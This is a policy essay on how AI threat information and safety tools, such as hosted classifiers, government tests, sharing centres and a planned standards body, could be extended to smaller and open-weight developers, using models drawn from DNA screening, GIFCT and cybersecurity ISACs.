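A developer's own statement that lack of access had weakened its safeguards would be more direct evidence than any refusal score. Z.ai, whose GLM models are among the strongest with open weights, would be a good source. Its staff wrote the November 2026 framework on open-weight risk with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They discuss nearly every difficulty of releasing open weights but do not say that exclusion from the Forum has deprived Z.ai of threat information.

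This is weak evidence that Z.ai has everything it needs. A company is unlikely to admit in a public document that it lacks information, and Z.ai's framework can't show whether Mistral or a university laboratory has what it needs. The framework does show that outsiders use the public material. Tse and colleagues cite the Forum's list of biological safeguards, *Deep Ignorance* and OpenAI's worst-case study, and they describe data filtering as one of the most durable defences.

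They also describe how Z.ai changed the way it releases its models. In August 2026 the company let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 first, then opened access more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. It didn't need confidential information from its rivals to take these precautions.

One of Tse and colleagues' recommendations does depend on information that outsiders lack. They suggest that an open-weight developer study how people abuse similar closed models to infer how people may be misusing downloaded copies of its own. Z.ai can monitor the customers of its own hosted service, but the records of how people try to misuse Claude, Gemini and GPT belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Z.ai can't reconstruct those records by hiring more biologists.

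## How could smaller developers be given access safely?

The safest way to help a small developer is to give it test results and working tools without the hazardous knowledge behind them. DNA manufacturers, social media companies and cybersecurity teams have each tried something like this. Small firms in those fields have gained most where someone else paid for the tools. Most equivalent schemes for AI are still plans.

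### Free screening tools for DNA manufacturers

Companies that make DNA to order need to notice when a customer is trying to buy the genetic material of a dangerous virus. A well-organised list of hazardous sequences would help them but could also help an attacker. Five manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to deal with this problem. A manufacturer may join if it follows the consortium's screening protocol, which requires comparing every order with a database of regulated pathogens and checking who the customer is. Members share the database, but each screens its own orders, so it doesn't have to show its customers' sequences to competitors.

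The consortium has long estimated that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The rest belongs to companies that may screen badly or not at all, and someone planning misuse has a strong reason to go to them. Screening is also harder for small manufacturers to afford, because even a company with few orders needs software and a biologist to review suspicious ones.

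Two non-profits now offer free screening tools to members and non-members. IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, provides open-source software called the Common Mechanism, which any manufacturer can download and run on its own computers. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, keeps its list of hazards secret and runs the screening as an online service. Encryption prevents the manufacturer from seeing the list and SecureDNA from seeing the order. In 2024, SecureDNA's developers reported having used the service to screen 67 million base pairs (the units of DNA) from manufacturers in the United States, Europe and China.

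Neither membership nor free software guarantees good screening. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, including consortium members. All but two shipped the order.

A later case shows how companies can benefit from a secret finding without learning it. Microsoft researchers discovered that AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins could get past screening software. They warned the software's developers in confidence, helped them fix the flaw, and published the work in *Science* in October 2025. A small manufacturer only had to install the update, after which the tools caught an average of 97 per cent of the variants most likely to be dangerous. The researchers left the sensitive data with IBBIS, which vets people who ask to see it.

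### Fingerprints of terrorist videos

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its members share a database of "hashes", short digital fingerprints that a computer calculates from an image or video. When a user uploads a file, a member can compare its hash with those in the database and decide for itself what to do about a match. Nobody can turn a hash back into the original video, so members can recognise propaganda without sharing copies of it. The database has grown to about two million hashes.

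To join, a company must ban terrorist content in its terms of service, have a way to act on reports of it, publish regular transparency reports and commit publicly to human rights. Tech Against Terrorism, a British organisation, helps applicants that fall short, and its help is free for small companies. Members have included JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that one Polish developer founded and ran alone for a long time. The Frontier Model Forum has similar requirements for published policies but advertises no such help.

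Large companies nevertheless control admission. WIRED reported in 2024 that the founding companies on GIFCT's board had declined to admit TikTok, partly because of concern about its Chinese owner. TikTok competes with several of those companies, so outsiders can't easily tell whether security or rivalry mattered more. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has criticised such arrangements as "content cartels". She warns that a mistake in a shared system spreads to every company that relies on it, and that the public can't inspect the database to find such mistakes. A shared biology classifier could likewise block a legitimate scientist at every company that uses it.

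Hashes also work better for videos than for questions about biology. A hash can only match a file that somebody has already found, but a user can phrase a dangerous question in many different ways. A tool for AI developers would have to identify dangerous questions by their meaning, which makes errors more likely.

### Cybersecurity's sharing centres

Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) let organisations in one industry, such as water, finance or health care, exchange warnings about cyberattacks. American industries began setting them up after a presidential directive in 1998. An organisation normally has to work in the relevant industry to join, and many centres charge larger members more. Members receive technical signs of an attack, such as the internet address it came from, along with advice on defence.

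Most centres use the Traffic Light Protocol, under which the sender labels each message to show how far it may travel.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need it |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
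| Clear | Anyone |

The labels rely on trust. They don't encrypt a document or create a legal penalty, so a centre that wants stronger enforcement has to write it into contracts or expel members who break the rules.

The Forum's three reporting tiers do a similar job to traffic-light labels, but they apply to kinds of information rather than individual messages. In the earlier example, Company A's study found that its model helped novices at one stage of laboratory work. The company could mark the overall result Clear, the stage Amber+Strict and its classifier's blind spot Red. It could then tell a vetted developer outside the Forum which stage was involved without revealing the blind spot.

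Small organisations gain a lot from free membership, but they can lose it quickly. The Multi-State ISAC, which serves American state and local governments, was free while federal money paid for it, and it attracted about 18,000 member organisations. The United States has about 91,000 local governments, so at most a fifth of them had joined even when membership was free. The federal government ended the centre's main funding in September 2025, and the centre began charging fees. CyberScoop's *Sen. Schumer seeks DHS plan on AI cyber coordination* reports that in May 2026 Senate minority leader Chuck Schumer cited the cuts when he questioned whether the Department of Homeland Security could help states and towns defend themselves against AI-assisted hacking.

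A free channel also needs contributors. The department runs another service, Automated Indicator Sharing, which sends technical warnings to any organisation that signs up. The department's inspector general found that the number of warnings fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, after a major federal contributor stopped sharing them through the service.

### Five options for AI

| Option | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach small and open-weight developers? | Does it limit leakage? | Who controls admission? |
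|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Forum's pilot with non-members | Planned; no outside participant announced | Probably not at first | Yes, while the group is small | The Forum and its members |
| AI sharing centre | Proposed in July 2025; no launch announced | Possibly, but mainly for cybersecurity | Depends on its size and rules | Government and industry, in a balance still undecided |
| Government tests and briefings | Running for a few large developers | Rarely so far, but they could | Yes, if only results leave the agency | The agency |
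| Finished tools | General classifiers are public; no specialist nuclear or biological service for outsiders is publicly known | Yes, though they can't protect downloaded copies | Yes, if the host limits use | Whoever runs the tool |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for launch by early 2027 | Unknown | Yes, if it shares standards and not findings | Probably its founders |

Government tests and finished tools look best for small developers, because both let a company act on restricted knowledge without having it. The other three options depend more on the recipient keeping secrets, or may supply no threat information.

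### The Forum's pilot

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 announced a plan to pilot voluntary sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies". In May the Forum was still working on the expansion. No outside company has since been publicly identified as a participant.

The order of admission favours companies such as xAI and Nvidia over a start-up that adapts someone else's model. Keeping the group small limits leaks and irrelevant messages, but the companies that most need help may not have a team that could contribute much.

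The Forum could let small companies sign its information-sharing agreement without becoming members. To make admission fair, it would also have to publish the entry criteria, give reasons for a refusal and let someone other than a competitor hear appeals. The Forum has not announced any of these measures.

Another part of the plan would probably do more for small developers. The Frontier Model Forum intends to share with the wider safety community tools that are too sensitive to publish. By May it also hoped to "develop, host and distribute" tools across the industry. If the Forum hosted a tool, a developer could use it without receiving the findings that went into it.

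Meserole, the Forum's executive director, advised Congress in June to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, arguing that building on trusted relationships would be faster. Trust does take time to build, but his advice also favours the channel he runs, which still includes only six companies. Strengthening that channel would help outsiders only if it also admitted them or shared useful information with them.

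### An AI sharing centre

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, a sharing centre for threats to AI security. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber office. It would be the first ISAC not tied to a particular industry. Its stated purpose was to share threat information across critical infrastructure, such as power and water, which suggests it would mainly help companies that use AI and could be hacked.

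Progress on the AI information-sharing center has been slow. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February the proposal was still a "pre-decisional memo". Nick Andersen of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, knew of no launch date. He said officials wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had and were still working out how to balance government and industry leadership. That balance would largely determine who controls admission.

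IT-ISAC, the IT industry's own sharing centre, thinks a new one is unnecessary. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, that nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing, and that the government can already send AI warnings through existing centres. This is convincing for cyberattacks but much less so for biology, because no existing ISAC specialises in measuring whether a language model could help someone make a pathogen. Even the Bioeconomy ISAC mainly protects biotechnology companies from hackers.

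In July 2026 the White House announced a narrower project, Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI systems discover. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials want AI companies, utilities and banks to stop duplicating one another's searches, and want engineers from industry and government to decide which flaws to fix first. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that the group includes developers of open-source AI models, though the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, didn't identify them.

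Gold Eagle therefore shows that Washington will share some security information with open developers. But its procedures would work badly for biology. Once a software company has fixed a flaw, it can usually announce it and tell customers to update, but there is no comparable fix for a dangerous ability in a downloaded model. Gold Eagle also leaves questions about liability and confidentiality unsettled, and Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to consider them before joining. A small company with one lawyer may decide that it is safer not to join.

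CISA's position adds to the uncertainty. The agency helps run Gold Eagle, but in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reported in November that public discussions of the administration's new AI task force had left CISA out. Experts told him the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. A sharing centre that depended on CISA could have the same trouble.

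A private proposal would include open developers from the start. In August 2026, Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Companies would confidentially report security incidents and near misses, and the exchange could publish reusable tests and advice. The draft rules would apply equally to open and proprietary systems, and no single vendor could control the findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

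SAFE's admission principles suit open-weight developers better than the Forum's do, but it focuses on incidents involving AI agents. Its backers could add biological warnings, though a network of that size should probably share only general ones, such as that a certain type of test misses a certain type of ability, and leave detailed threat models to a smaller group.

### Government tests and briefings

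A government agency could test a small developer's model on restricted questions and tell the developer how the model did. For example, the agency might report that the model gives strong help with one broad stage of laboratory work and little with the others. The developer would then know where to concentrate its safeguards.

The agency should run the model on its own computers, because the developer could record any questions sent to its servers. Companies that keep their weights secret may hesitate to hand over a copy, but an open-weight developer intends to publish its weights anyway, so it has less reason to object to sharing them early. The agency would also have to limit repeat tests, since a developer could otherwise adjust its model until it passed without making it any safer. It should also keep the scores private at first, because people seeking to misuse a model could use a public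 ranking to choose which one to download.

Running such a test need not cost much. SecureBio's study of refusals collected 5,420 answers from each model. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long and tokens cost $10 per million, generating one model's answers would cost about $54. Marking would add to that, but other AI models can do much of it. Writing good questions and having experts interpret the results account for most of the expense, which an agency could spread over every developer that used the service.

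CAISI and UK AISI already have much of the necessary expertise, but their known partners are large. Meserole has asked for clearer rules on when the US government might have to disclose information that companies give it voluntarily. Small developers need that assurance too, and they have fewer lawyers to negotiate it. Two bills in Congress could widen testing by making it compulsory. InfoCom reported in September that the FRONTIER Act would require laboratories to submit new models to independent evaluators, and that a bill still in preparation would let the commerce secretary require safety tests before release. Companies would benefit from the results only if the testers explained them.

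The EU AI Office has an advantage over CAISI because the European code of practice already allows it to support smaller companies with outside evaluations. But it has not publicly launched a hosted biological or nuclear test. It also enforces the law, so a company might hesitate to show it an early model with a serious fault. A separate testing team that didn't pass early results to the enforcement staff would reduce this problem. UK AISI has no enforcement role, so it is easier to approach, but it has limited time for models behind the frontier.

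### Tools that keep the knowledge inside

Developers can already get general safety classifiers without joining the Forum. Meta's Llama Guard, which anyone can download, has a category for weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, classifies conversations according to whatever written policy a developer supplies. But a small company that doesn't know which virology questions are dangerous can't write a good policy about them.

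Smaller developers could use experts' judgement through a specialist classifier that has it built in, such as Anthropic's nuclear classifier. If Anthropic or the NNSA hosted that classifier for others, a small developer could send it conversations and receive a warning when one looked dangerous, without seeing the NNSA's list of indicators.

Users could still learn something by sending many slightly different questions and noting which ones triggered a warning. The host should therefore check who its customers are, limit how many queries each can send and watch for systematic probing. It would also need to protect the conversations, which may contain trade secrets or personal information. Encryption like SecureDNA's might partly solve this, but matching DNA sequences is much simpler than judging the meaning of a conversation, so it might be slow or expensive here.

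A hosted classifier can't protect downloaded copies of a model, so a tool that finds hazardous text in the data before training is more useful to open-weight developers.

Someone could use such a filter to gather hazardous material efficiently, by running it on a large collection of scientific papers and keeping everything it marked as dangerous. Even if the host ran the filter itself and returned only the harmless documents, a user who kept the original collection could compare the two and find out what was missing. Access to a filter should therefore be more tightly restricted than access to a conversation classifier. A less risky alternative is for an expert organisation to prepare a large, filtered collection of scientific text that any developer could use. The organisation would have to keep the list of removed documents private and avoid starting from a public collection, which others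 could compare with the filtered one.

### The planned standards body

OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, as Stan reports. According to later reports, the body was expected to set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting and to certify outside auditors. Nobody has explained how it would enforce its rules.

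FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator that the companies use as their model, has a protection for small firms that the companies' plan lacks. Most American brokers that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and can overturn its decisions to refuse membership. An AI developer rejected by a body without government oversight would have no such appeal unless the body's founders created one.

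Standards could help smaller companies if the body published them and also certified auditors whom anyone could hire. With a list of trusted evaluators, a developer would not have to judge their expertise itself. But the body might also require a demanding biological test without supplying the questions, which would leave a small developer with no means of meeting the standard. The founders should therefore give every developer access to any restricted test that their standards require, through an independent evaluator if necessary.

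The White House accord that six large companies signed in September could have a similar effect. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no detailed technical standards for auditors. The signatories will probably work out many of those details at their regular meetings, where smaller developers aren't guaranteed a place.

### Objections to wider access

The most obvious drawback of adding recipients is that a leak becomes more likely. Suppose each company that receives a document has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 6 per cent with six companies, 26 per cent with 30 and 63 per cent with 100. The real rate is unknown, and some small companies would be easy targets for hackers. This is a good reason not to send full threat models to every developer. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a test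 score or a hosted tool, because neither gives the recipient the dangerous document.

A Chinese company could pass a detailed warning to its government. That risk, along with the accusations of copying and the limits of export control law, justifies caution about sharing raw findings. These concerns apply less to Mistral and Cohere, which are based in countries allied with the United States, so a rule excluding every foreign company would be too broad.

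Withholding threat information from Chinese developers also puts Americans at risk. Anyone in the United States can download Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and a domestic attacker could misuse it as easily as a foreign one. CAISI could privately tell Z.ai which broad types of question the model's safeguards failed to catch, without revealing the test. That wouldn't fix copies already in circulation, but it could make the next model safer. However, a Chinese company might not trust the American government with an unreleased model. SecureDNA's work with Chinese manufacturers suggests that a non-profit in a neutral country could be more acceptable to both sides.

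Forum members may also object to free riding. They pay for expensive tests and share the results, so a company that receives the same information for nothing gains an advantage over them. If too many companies do this, members may stop contributing. The collapse of Automated Indicator Sharing shows how much a channel can depend on a few sources. But a warning doesn't lose its value when another company uses it to prevent an attack, and a disaster involving a small developer's model would hurt the whole industry.

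Small developers can also contribute information and money. Open-weight companies could report how well their safeguards survive further training, which would help Meta, Google and OpenAI when they publish model weights. Fees could vary with revenue, as they do at many cybersecurity centres. Twenty small developers paying $25,000 a year each would raise $500,000, as much as the Forum's 2025 revenue divided equally among its members.
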